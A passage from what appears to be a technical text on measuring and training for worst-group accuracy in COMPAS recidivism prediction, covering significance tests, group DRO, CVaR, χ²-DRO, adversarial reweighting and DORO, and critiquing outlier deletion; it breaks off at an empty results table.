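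Changing the split shows more of the uncertainty. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, trained a gradient boosting model on 20 random splits of the two-year file, each holding out a third of the people for testing. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, compared with roughly 0.3 across the ten seeds of Zhai and colleagues. The mean accuracy of 71.4% is high enough for these data to suggest that one of the features leaks the label, but the spread is about what the margin formula predicts.

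Friedler and colleagues compared a range of fairness methods in 2019 and, according to Gardner and colleagues, found that many gave different results on different splits of the data. The comparison did not include methods designed to improve worst-group performance.

Random splits still reuse the same people, so 20 splits are not 20 independent experiments. The Nadeau–Bengio correction allows for the overlap by using this standard error for the mean of *J* splits, where *S* is the standard deviation across them:

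$$\text{SE}=S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

Treating the results of the 20 COMPAS splits as independent gives a 95% margin of ±0.4 points, while the corrected margin is ±1.5 points. The second term does not shrink as *J* grows, so running more splits cannot eliminate the uncertainty.

### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models on the same test people can be much more precise than either model's own accuracy, because people on whom the models agree do not affect the difference. Suppose that two models disagree about 200 of 2,165 people, and that the first is right about 115 of them and the second about 85. The first model is 1.4 points more accurate. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the difference looks like noise. McNemar's test, which is a paired test, uses only the disagreements:

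$$z=\frac{115-85}{\sqrt{115+85}}=2.1$$

A difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the models were equally accurate. A paired test is appropriate because both models are evaluated on the same people. Comparing one model's accuracy for men and women requires an unpaired test because the two groups contain different people.

McNemar's test also works within a single group chosen in advance, but it does not apply directly to worst-group accuracy when the two models have different worst groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), a paper on learning from people's preferences, uses a procedure that would also suit COMPAS. The procedure finds each method's worst-group result for every split and seed, subtracts one method's result from the other's, averages the differences over the 50 seeds in each split and then over 100 splits, and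 applies the Nadeau–Bengio correction. According to the paper, the correction is only approximate for a worst-group measure and does not cover uncertainty from the choice of groups.

The average of the worst-group accuracies from many splits is never higher than the lowest average accuracy of any group, and it is usually lower because the group with the lowest accuracy may change from split to split. A paper should specify which of the two it reports.

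### Testing very small groups

Leaving out every group with fewer than 30 people in the test set, as Narla did in one check, makes results more stable but hides how the model treats those people. Another approach is to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. The 32 Asian defendants make up 0.4% of the two-year file, so a model could be wrong about all of them and still pass.

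Ferrara and colleagues instead adapt the test to the size of the group. Their method, which is also part of Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), compares the share of people flagged inside a group with the share flagged outside it. If there are at least 30 flagged and 30 unflagged people both inside and outside the group, the method uses an ordinary large-sample test. Otherwise it starts from a flat prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely, updates it with the observed counts and simulates the difference between the two shares many times. It reports a disparity if the central 95% of the simulated differences excludes zero.

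Ferrara and colleagues tested race, sex and three age bands on COMPAS, alone and in every combination. For one small group, a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points found a violation in about half of the 20 splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same answer in all of them. The test also shows when a group is too small for it to detect a disparity. If a model flags 40% of people overall, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least 8 members are flagged. If the model flags 90% overall, the test needs a group of at least 35 to detect a disadvantage, even when every member is flagged. At sizes below such limits, which Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", failing to find a disparity is not evidence of equal treatment.

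These experiments concern demographic parity, but the same approach works for accuracy. With a flat prior, 8 correct predictions out of 17 give a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 69%. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. Race, sex and age produce 81 non-empty groups on COMPAS, so about four would fail a 5% test by chance even if the model treated them all alike. The Holm adjustment, which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* applies across its six groups, reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

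## Training for worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training counts every person equally, so a small group has little influence on the model. Methods that aim to improve worst-group accuracy give extra weight to people whose outcomes the model currently predicts badly. Group-aware methods use each training example's group label, such as race or sex, to give more weight to the group with the highest loss. Group-blind methods use only features and outcomes, and give more weight to high-loss examples from any group.

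Group-blind methods exist because developers often have no group labels. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give the example of American lenders, who must comply with fair-lending law but generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex. Zhai and colleagues add that it can be hard to identify every group that needs protection. COMPAS records both race and sex, so an experimenter who tests a group-blind method on it must withhold the group labels during training and use them only to measure the result.

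### Group DRO

Group DRO, the standard group-aware method, minimizes the highest average loss of any group:

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Researchers also call this goal minimax fairness. Lahoti and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In every round, it calculates each group's average loss, multiplies the group's weight by exp(step size × loss), rescales the weights, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.70 and 0.60. With a step size of 0.1, the weights after one round are 50.25% and 49.75%. If the losses stayed the same for 100 rounds, the weights would reach 73% and 27%.

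A low training loss for a small group does not guarantee accuracy on new members of that group (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). A common remedy is to add C/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of people from the group in the training data, so that small groups get more weight. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) use C = 5 in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. If 70% of ProPublica's filtered file were used for training, this would add 0.27 to the loss for white women (about 337 people) and 0.10 to the loss for men who are not white (about 2,363).

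### DRO without group labels

Group-blind DRO gives every example its own weight. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's loss on every example.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted average loss as high as possible, within a set limit on how far they may depart from equal weights.
3. Adjust the model to reduce that weighted average.

Without a limit, all the weight would go to the single worst example. CVaR and χ²-DRO differ only in the limit they set. Under CVaR, no example may have more than 1/α times its ordinary weight, so the worst permitted weighting spreads all the weight evenly over the worst-predicted fraction α of the examples.

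Take ten invented losses and α = 0.3. Each example ordinarily has 10% of the weight, so CVaR's cap is 33.3%.

| Loss | Ordinary weight | CVaR weight | χ²-DRO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 10% each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 33.3% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 33.3% | 77% |
| Weighted average loss | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.43 |

CVaR also has a formula that avoids searching over weights. It uses a threshold η and counts only the part of each loss above it:

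$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\}$$

With η = 0.7, the three highest losses exceed the threshold by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These excesses add up to 1.5, an average of 0.15 over all ten examples. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0.5, and adding η gives 1.2, the same as in the table. A threshold of 0.5 gives 1.27 and a threshold of 1.2 gives 1.30, both too high. The best threshold separates the worst 30% of the losses from the others.

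### Why CVaR protects groups it cannot identify

If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR at α. CVaR is the highest average loss over all weightings that give each person at most 1/α times the ordinary weight. One of these weightings gives equal weight to the members of a single group and none to anybody else, since each member of a group with a share of at least α then gets at most 1/α times the ordinary weight. CVaR is therefore at least as high as that group's average loss.

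In the example, any group of three or more people has an average loss of at most 1.20. A group of four with losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 averages 0.83. The two people with losses of 1.2 and 1.5 average 1.35, above the bound, but they make up only 20% of the data.

The guarantee holds only if α is no larger than the smallest group's share. Women are 19% of the two-year file, so α = 0.19 covers both sexes. White women are 8% of ProPublica's filtered file, so covering them requires α = 0.08. Covering the two Native American women in that file would require α = 0.0003, which amounts to training on the two people the model predicts worst.

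The guarantee is also weak on COMPAS because it limits the loss, not the number of errors. With the log loss and a 50% cutoff, a wrong prediction has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693. Ordinary models are wrong about roughly a third of the people, so the worst-predicted 19% are all errors and CVaR at α = 0.19 is at least 0.693. A useless model that gives everybody a 50% chance of a new arrest has a CVaR of exactly 0.693, because that is its loss on every person. A model cannot beat it on CVaR unless its training error is below 19%.

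CVaR training on COMPAS therefore pushes predicted probabilities towards 50%, so a small change in the model can flip many predicted labels. This may contribute to the unstable accuracy discussed in the next section, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to outliers.

### χ²-DRO

χ²-DRO has no cap on individual weights. It limits how unequal they are overall. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is an example's weight divided by its ordinary weight, the average of (*r*<sub>i</sub> − 1)² may not exceed (1/α − 1)². For α = 0.3, this limit is 5.44. The permitted weightings include all of CVaR's and some more extreme ones, so the χ²-DRO loss is always at least as high as CVaR and also bounds every group's loss.

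In the example, χ²-DRO puts 77% of the weight on one person, more than twice CVaR's cap. If that person's label is wrong, the model will mostly learn from an error. The problem with the 50% prediction also applies, because that model's χ²-DRO loss is also 0.693.

### Adversarial reweighting

Lahoti and colleagues tried to avoid chasing individual errors with adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which trains two models against each other. The learner predicts the outcome. The adversary takes each person's features and outcome and produces a score between 0 and 1, which determines the person's weight:

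$$\lambda_i=1+n\cdot\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Training adjusts the adversary to raise the learner's weighted loss and the learner to reduce it. Every person in the data keeps a weight of at least 1. Lahoti and colleagues found that a simple linear adversary worked best on small datasets. A linear adversary cannot easily single out one unusual case and can raise weights only for broad types of people, such as young people with a new arrest. The hope is that these types overlap with the groups the model performs poorly on.

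"Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning" tests ARL on COMPAS with four groups (Black men, Black women, white men and white women). It measures performance by AUC, which is the same as concordance for a yes-or-no outcome. Its baseline for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a form of χ²-DRO.

| Method | Uses race and sex in training | Overall AUC | Lowest group AUC |
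|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 0.748 | 0.674 |
| ARL | no | 0.743 | 0.658 |
| DRO, tuned as its inventors advise | no | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | no | 0.699 | 0.616 |
| Weights inverse to group size | yes | 0.744 | 0.679 |
| ARL, adversary given race, sex and outcome | yes | 0.747 | 0.681 |

On COMPAS, ARL did slightly worse than ordinary training, and DRO did much worse. Even the methods that used race and sex raised the lowest group AUC by at most 0.007. On the Adult census data, ARL raised it from 0.867 to 0.881. The COMPAS test set probably had only about 170 white women, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are well within the margin of error.

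Lahoti and colleagues blame noisy labels and the difficulty of identifying the groups from the other columns. A linear model predicting a person's group from the features and outcome was right about sex 78% of the time and about race 61% of the time. Men make up 81% of the two-year file, so guessing "man" for everyone would be more accurate than the model. Among Black and white defendants, guessing "Black" for everyone would be right 60% of the time. A linear adversary therefore had almost no information for identifying these groups.

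The study also included a method that narrows the gap in false positive rates between groups. On COMPAS, it reduced the lowest AUC of any group to 0.645.

### Trees against robust methods

Gardner and colleagues ran the largest comparison that includes COMPAS, training over 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets. Four kinds were tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and these had no step to protect any group. The others were seven robust methods, three fairness methods that used gradient-boosted trees, and three ordinary baselines.

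For COMPAS, which has four race-by-sex groups, their appendix gives the highest accuracy each model reached in any configuration. The two accuracies in the same row may come from different configurations.

| Model | Kind | Configurations | Best overall accuracy | Best worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MWLD | robust | 6,075 | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| LightGBM | trees | 12,544 | 73.4% | 71.8% |
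| DORO, χ² version | robust | 12,150 | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Neural network | baseline | 405 | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| XGBoost | trees | 1,944 | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| DORO, CVaR version | robust | 12,150 | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Support vector machine | baseline | 576 | 72.3% | 70.7% |
| Marginal DRO | robust | not listed | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| Random forest | trees | 640 | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| Fairness constraint in training | fairness | 1,000 | 73.2% | 70.2% |
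| Fairness preprocessing | fairness | 2,500 | 72.4% | 70.2% |
| GBM | trees | 100 | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | robust | 1,620 | 70.2% | 68.2% |
| χ²-DRO | robust | 2,835 | 69.1% | 67.6% |
| Logistic regression | baseline | 8 | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| Fairness postprocessing | fairness | 100 | 68.9% | 62.3% |
| CVaR-DRO | robust | 2,835 | 62.7% | 60.6% |

MWLD (maximum weighted loss discrepancy) is ordinary training with an added penalty on the variance of the losses. Marginal DRO is another variant of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). DORO ignores the highest losses.

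Gardner and colleagues conclude that tree ensembles match or beat the robust and fairness methods on every dataset. On COMPAS, though, MWLD has the highest worst-group accuracy, 1.1 points above LightGBM. The test set had only about 720 people, so this difference is at most four people. The smallest group probably had fewer than 60. Gardner and colleagues plot their exact binomial intervals without printing the values, but for an accuracy of 72% on 56 people, such an interval runs from roughly 58% to 83%, which covers every figure in the last column.

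The table also gives an advantage to models with many configurations, because the best of 12,000 tries is more likely to be high by chance than the best of eight. This probably helps explain why several models exceed the usual ceiling of about 67%. A fairer comparison uses the tree ensembles' default settings, which involve no search. With these settings, worst-group accuracy was 68.4% for GBM, 66.7% for LightGBM, 65.4% for XGBoost and 59.6% for the random forest. Untuned GBM still did slightly better than the best of 2,835 configurations of χ²-DRO.

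The ordinary neural network is the most informative baseline because the robust methods also train neural networks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training objective. On COMPAS, worst-group accuracy was 3.3 points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training, 3.9 points lower with χ²-DRO and 10.9 points lower with CVaR.

The larger datasets give more reliable evidence. On ACS Income, which has about 499,000 census records, worst-group accuracy was 79.6% for XGBoost, 79.1% for the ordinary network, 78.3% for group DRO, 64.1% for χ²-DRO and 58.2% for CVaR. So trees were only slightly better than an ordinary network, and most of their lead over DRO came from DRO lowering the network's worst-group accuracy.

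Trees were also cheaper to tune. On ACS Income, the full XGBoost hyperparameter search took one day on a CPU, while the χ²-DRO search took 58 days of GPU time. That is about $74 against $10,000 at the prices Gardner and colleagues use. The cost matters less for COMPAS because the dataset is small.

Gardner and colleagues searched settings that researchers commonly use, and they do not claim that robust training can never work. Standard training procedures for tree ensembles cannot use the DRO losses, so the study does not show whether a robust tree ensemble would do better still. They could not explain why tree ensembles do well across groups, but suspect that the cause is the trees' high overall accuracy. The COMPAS figures fit this explanation, since LightGBM's best overall and worst-group accuracies differ by only 1.6 points, which leaves a robust method a very small gap to close.

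### Newer comparisons

Later research supports Gardner and colleagues' doubts about CVaR and χ²-DRO but also shows that group DRO can help a great deal when the groups include the outcome. Kim and colleagues compared these methods with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, such a model predicts labels for new rows without further training. The study used five datasets, none of them COMPAS, and formed four groups from each attribute by crossing it with the outcome.

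| Method | Uses true groups in training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR-DRO | no | 45.6% |
| XGBoost | no | 46.0% |
| χ²-DRO | no | 47.8% |
| TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model | no | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3, retrained with more weight on the rarer outcome | no | 48.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 71.8% |
| DR-TFM | no | 72.6% |

CVaR, χ²-DRO, trees and the foundation model score within about two points of one another. Group DRO scores much higher, and DR-TFM, the method Kim and colleagues propose, matches it without using the true groups. DR-TFM sorts the people with each outcome into clusters, treats the clusters as groups, and applies group DRO to 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters.

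The large gain depends on how the study defines its groups. Ordinary training gives lower accuracy for people with the rarer outcome, and DR-TFM can correct this without knowing anyone's race or sex, because the training data always include the outcome. Moving an ordinary model's cutoff might achieve much of this gain, but none of the study's baselines sets the cutoff to balance accuracy between the two outcomes. The retrained TabPFN-3 is the closest baseline to this, and its small gain is some evidence that rebalancing alone is not enough.

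The advantage was smaller on census income data. DR-TFM averaged 71.1% within three states, against 66.1% for XGBoost. When the models were trained on data from Massachusetts and tested on data from Michigan, DR-TFM fell to 66.4%, while XGBoost reached 72.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest the estimated groups did not match the real ones.

For COMPAS with groups defined only by race and sex, a tuned tree ensemble or ordinary network is the best default. If the groups also include the two-year label, group DRO is worth trying, but it should be compared with an ordinary model whose classification threshold has been adjusted. Nearly half of the people in the two-year file have a new arrest, so ordinary training probably favors the more common outcome less than it does on Kim and colleagues' more imbalanced datasets. The rate is 36% in the corrected file, which leaves more room to improve on ordinary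 training.

Zhai, one of the inventors of DORO, has also become more sceptical of reweighting. The doctoral thesis *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) concludes that heuristics such as reweighting samples "usually do not work as expected" when the data change between training and use. One reason is that a very flexible model can fit every training example almost perfectly. All the losses are then close to zero, so changing their weights makes little difference.

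### Choosing which model to keep

A training run produces a slightly different model after every epoch, or pass through the data, and a search over settings produces many runs. Experimenters usually keep the model that performs best on validation data, which are separate from the training and test sets. Choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data, so a method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose a model.

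Many papers choose models this way, as Zhai and colleagues do for their group-blind methods on COMPAS. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses worst-group validation accuracy to choose both the settings and the stopping point. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks in its results table whether each method uses group labels for training or only for tuning and early stopping. More papers should do this, because "no group labels" can otherwise mean either none in training or none at all.

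Without group labels, the experimenter needs a substitute for worst-group accuracy, and each has a weakness:

- **Validation CVaR** matches the training objective but can be a poor guide to accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found that χ²-DRO and group DRO models with the best CVaR could have much lower worst-group accuracy than those with the best overall accuracy. Tree ensembles hardly suffered from this.
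- **Overall accuracy** is a better guide. Its median correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.87 across Gardner and colleagues' datasets and models. But it tends to favour settings close to ordinary training. At α = 1, for example, CVaR is simply the average loss.
- **Accuracy on estimated groups**, which Kim and colleagues use for DR-TFM, works only if the estimated groups resemble the real ones.

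The choice of tuning criterion can matter more than the training method. In Lahoti and colleagues' experiment, tuning DRO for overall AUC rather than with its inventors' procedure raised the lowest group AUC on COMPAS from 0.572 to 0.616. That gain is nearly three times the difference between ARL and ordinary training. *ProME* (2026), which proposes another method that trains without group labels, still treats model selection as a problem to solve.

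Even choosing α may require group information, because the CVaR guarantee holds only if α is no larger than the smallest group's share. A developer might know this share from a census without group labels for individuals, but would still have to decide which groups to consider.

Even with group labels for validation, it is hard to choose the best epoch on COMPAS. The smallest group's measured accuracy is so uncertain that the epoch that scores best out of several hundred will look better than it is, and may not be the best on new data.

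A fair comparison on COMPAS gives every method the same number of hyperparameter configurations and the same selection rule. Results are worth reporting both for the model with the best overall validation accuracy and for the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. If a group-blind method beats ordinary training only when models are selected by worst-group accuracy, its advantage depends on group labels. An experimenter who has those labels should also try group DRO.

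## Removing outliers from the training data

CVaR and χ²-DRO concentrate training on the people with the highest losses, and on COMPAS they usually lower accuracy, even for the worst group. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to outliers. A wrong record tends to have a high loss, so a few wrong records could dominate the training. They leave out the people with the highest losses, which makes both methods stable on COMPAS. But this stability is weak evidence that the omitted records are wrong, because new arrests are so hard to predict from these data that many correctly recorded people also have high losses.

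### The deletion experiment

Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on data from 5,049 people, using ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO separately. After every epoch, they measured test accuracy on average and for the worst of four overlapping groups. Both DRO methods scored below ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated between epochs even though their losses fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimisation was working and that outliers in the data caused the low, unstable accuracy.

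They then deleted suspected outliers from the training set:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Delete the 200 people with the highest loss.
3. Start again with a fresh network on the people who remain, and stop after five rounds.

This removed 1,000 people and left 4,049. When Zhai and colleagues trained all three methods on the smaller set, the DRO curves became smooth. Before the deletion, the axes of their plots had to extend down to 45% for average accuracy and 40% for worst-group accuracy. Afterwards, they start at 64% and 60%.

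Finally, they flipped the labels of about 810 people, a random 20% of those remaining. ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may delete good records and keep bad ones. In the 2025 thesis, which repeats the experiment with the same numbers, Zhai adds that both DRO methods beat ERM on the reduced data. Zhai also raises the objection that high-loss people "are not necessarily outliers", and answers it with the flipped-label experiment. This answer is incomplete because the experiment shows that wrong labels can make DRO unstable, but the original instability may have had another cause.

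The thesis defines outliers as samples that differ greatly from most of the dataset, but a high loss means that the model predicted a sample's outcome badly. A 45-year-old with one prior offence is typical of the dataset but will have a high loss if arrested again. Someone with a very unusual record can have a low loss if the model predicts the outcome correctly.

### How DORO works

Deleting people in advance means training several extra models, and it does not suit data that arrive continuously. DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, leaves people out during training instead. It has two settings: ε, the share of each batch to ignore, and α, the share of the rest to concentrate on. On COMPAS, a search over settings chose ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, with batches of 128 people. Each training step then goes as follows:

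1. Calculate the loss of all 128 people and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Set aside the 25 people with the highest losses (20% of 128, rounded down).
3. Calculate CVaR on the other 103, which is the average loss of the worst-predicted half, about 51 people.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that average.

If ℓ₍₁₎ is the highest loss in a batch of *n* people, ℓ₍₂₎ the next highest and so on, and *k* is the number set aside, then the quantity to minimize is:

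$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\max(\ell_{(j)}-\eta,\,0)\right\},\qquad k=\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor$$

This is the CVaR formula from the previous section without the *k* highest losses. The χ² version of DORO also removes the people with those losses, then applies χ²-DRO to the rest.

The ten invented losses from the previous section have an average of 0.60. With α = 0.5, CVaR averages the five highest and gives 0.96. DORO with ε = 0.2 first drops the highest fifth of the batch, 1.5 and 1.2, then averages the four highest of the remaining eight, which gives 0.625. DORO's loss is therefore much closer to the ordinary training loss than to CVaR.

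Zhai and colleagues point out that DORO, unlike deletion, does not discard any data. It chooses which examples to set aside anew in each batch, so nobody is permanently excluded. But a person whose loss stays near the top will be set aside almost every time, so the practical difference may be small.

A model with 69% accuracy is wrong about roughly 39 people in a batch of 128. The 25 people DORO sets aside are all among those 39, because with a 50% cutoff every wrong prediction has a higher loss than every correct one. The step therefore uses about 14 people the model gets wrong and 37 it gets right but is least sure about. Tuned this way, a method meant to concentrate on badly predicted people trains mostly on people the model already predicts correctly.

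### Results on COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues report means over ten seeds, with intervals that cover only the choice of seed.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.83% ± 0.18 | 69.31% ± 0.19 |
| CVaR | 68.22% ± 0.30 | 68.52% ± 0.31 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.11% ± 0.05 | 69.38% ± 0.10 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.32% ± 0.60 | 67.93% ± 0.40 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.22% ± 0.11 | 69.62% ± 0.16 |

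DORO raises worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points over CVaR and by 1.9 points over χ²-DRO. Most of that gain only recovers accuracy that DRO had lost relative to ERM. The better DORO version beats ERM by 0.39 points. In the test set of 2,165 people, that is about two more people classified correctly if the worst group is women, or seven if it is men.

Model selection can easily produce differences of this size. Zhai and colleagues chose the best of 300 epochs in each run by worst-group accuracy. They also tuned α for DRO and both α and ε for DORO, while ERM has neither setting, so DORO had more chances to score well by luck. If two equally good models disagree about 100 of the 2,165 people, one will get at least ten more people right than the other about a third of the time.

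This matters most if the same people's data were used both to choose the models and to test them. Zhai and colleagues write that 70% of the COMPAS data are for training and the rest are "the validation/testing data", which suggests that the same 30% served both purposes. The README for their code does not settle the question, because it contains commands only for two larger datasets and links to a separate notebook for the deletion experiment. Unless the notebook shows otherwise, it is safest to treat the COMPAS accuracies as the best of many tries on the test set.

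The 5,049 people in the training set almost certainly came from the uncorrected two-year file, since 5,049 is 70% of its 7,214 people. The same share would be 4,351 people in the corrected file and 4,320 after ProPublica's filters. About 700 of the 5,049 should therefore be among the 998 people who were screened too late. Removing people with high losses does not fix this error, because the 998 resemble other people with a new arrest and their losses are unlikely to stand out.

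The case for DORO is stronger on the other two datasets that Zhai and colleagues used. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments. The table gives the better DRO method and the better DORO version for each dataset.

| | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of ERM | 30.7% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
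| Tuned ε | 0.2 | 0.005 or 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst-group accuracy, ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy, DRO | 68.2% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy, DORO | 69.2% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO also made training on CelebA more stable. The standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0 for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ²-DRO. But the gain in worst-group accuracy depends on having group labels for validation. When Zhai and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 45.4%, compared with 45.8% for ERM.

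On COMPAS, DORO works best when it ignores a fifth of every batch, 20 to 40 times the best share for the other datasets in this table. For CelebA, Zhai and colleagues suggest that the best share to ignore, ε, should be close to the true share of bad data, which they estimate at about 0.5%. By the same reasoning, about a fifth of the COMPAS records would be bad.

### Wrong records and unpredictable people

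ProPublica's check of its name matching gives a much better estimate of the share of bad records, 3.75%. At that rate, the training set of 5,049 would contain about 190 bad matches, fewer than Zhai and colleagues deleted in the first round. Some of the bad matches would also have low losses, because a wrong match can produce the right label by chance. Most of the 1,000 deleted people therefore probably had correct matches. Unrecorded offences could add many more errors, but only if the goal is to predict offending rather than arrests.

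A model with 69% accuracy gets about 1,550 of the 5,049 people wrong, which is enough errors to account for 1,000 deletions even if every record is correct. Suppose 100 people have identical features and 30 of them have a new arrest. The best prediction a model can make is a 30% chance of a new arrest for each person. The 30 people with a new arrest then have a loss of 1.20, and the other 70 have a loss of 0.36. A rule that deletes the records with the highest loss will delete those 30 first, even though all 100 records are correct.

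Suppose 30 of 100 similar people have a new arrest. If the rule deletes 20 of those 30, only 10 of the remaining 80 have a new arrest, and a model trained on those 80 will give similar people a 12.5% chance instead of the true 30%. Deleting people whose outcomes are hard to predict makes the outcome look more certain than it is, so the model understates the risk of low-risk people and overstates the risk of high-risk people.

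Test accuracy will not reveal this problem. The best yes-or-no prediction for these people is "no new arrest" both before and after the deletion, and it is right for about 70% of them. Stable accuracy after deleting 1,000 people is therefore not evidence that they were bad data. The log loss on an untouched test set is a better check, because it rises when a model becomes too confident.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) assumes in its formal set-up that every set of features has only one true label. Under this assumption, there is no difference between a label that is wrong and one that the features cannot predict. The assumption is reasonable for photographs, where two identical pictures show the same hair colour. On COMPAS it would mean that if two people have the same age, sex, charge and criminal history but only one is arrested again, one of their records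 must be wrong. This is implausible for arrests, but calling people with high loss outliers comes close to assuming it.

### Instability without any wrong records

Even on perfectly clean data, DRO may have nothing to gain over ERM. Suppose that the loss simply counts errors, so that a wrong prediction costs 1 and a correct one costs 0. *Boosted CVaR Classification* proves that no model then has a lower CVaR than the model with the fewest errors, because CVaR depends only on the overall error rate:

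$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\right\}$$

With an error rate of 31% and α = 0.5, the worst-predicted half consists of all the errors and some correct predictions, so its error rate is 62%. The only way to lower that rate is to make fewer errors overall, which is already the aim of ERM. This result holds for models that always give the same answer to the same input. *Boosted CVaR Classification* avoids it by choosing at random among many models for each prediction, so that no one person is always misclassified.

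In practice DRO methods train with the log loss. As the previous section showed, CVaR with a small α then favours a model that gives everybody a 50% chance, at a loss of 0.693 per person. Unpredictable outcomes have the same effect even at α = 0.5. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 31% of people, roughly the error rate of ERM on these data. Each person it gets wrong can be paired with someone with the same features whom it gets right, since otherwise the opposite prediction would be better. These pairs form a subset in which half the people with any given features have a new arrest, so no model can do better there than the 50% prediction.

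The subset contains twice 31%, or 62%, of the people. CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average loss of the worst-predicted half, so it is at least as high as the average over this subset. No model can therefore have a CVaR below 0.693. This lower bound holds whenever α is at most twice the error rate of the best model.

Successful CVaR training on COMPAS thus moves every prediction towards 50%, where tiny changes in the model flip many predicted labels but hardly affect the loss. Zhai and colleagues plotted this pattern, with losses of around 0.7 that fall steadily while accuracy jumps around. They were right that it does not look like a failure of optimisation, but it can occur without outliers.

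The calculation also matches the observed results after each change to the data. Removing 1,000 of the examples that ERM misclassifies reduces its errors from 1,550 to about 550, and flipping a fifth of the labels brings the error rate back up.

| Training data | Approximate error rate of the best model | Twice that rate | Can a model beat the 50% prediction on CVaR at α = 0.5? | Observed DRO training |
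|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,049 people | 31% | 62% | no | unstable |
| 1,000 highest losses deleted | 14% | 27% | yes | stable |
| Then 20% of labels flipped | 28% | 56% | no | unstable |
| All 5,049, with DORO at ε = 0.2 | 14% of those kept | 28% | yes | more stable |

These figures assume α = 0.5, the value used for the main results, because Zhai and colleagues do not give one for the deletion experiment. For χ²-DRO, a similar calculation shows that no model can beat the 50% prediction at α = 0.5 if the best model's mean squared error is at least 0.125. That error is about 0.2 on the original data, at most 0.12 after the deletion, and at least 0.16 after the labels are flipped.

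Unpredictable outcomes and wrong records both explain the experiment's result, but unpredictability is the likelier main cause because there are too few known wrong records to explain the result alone. Even if all 190 or so bad matches were among ERM's errors, deleting them would lower the error rate only from 31% to 28%. Twice 28% is still more than α, so CVaR would still favour the 50% prediction.

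A smaller α makes matters worse, as expected. Following the theory, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) set α in *Alpha and Prejudice* to 9.46%, the share of the smallest sex-by-race group in their version of COMPAS. The table shows the means of ten runs.

| Method | Uses sex and race in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
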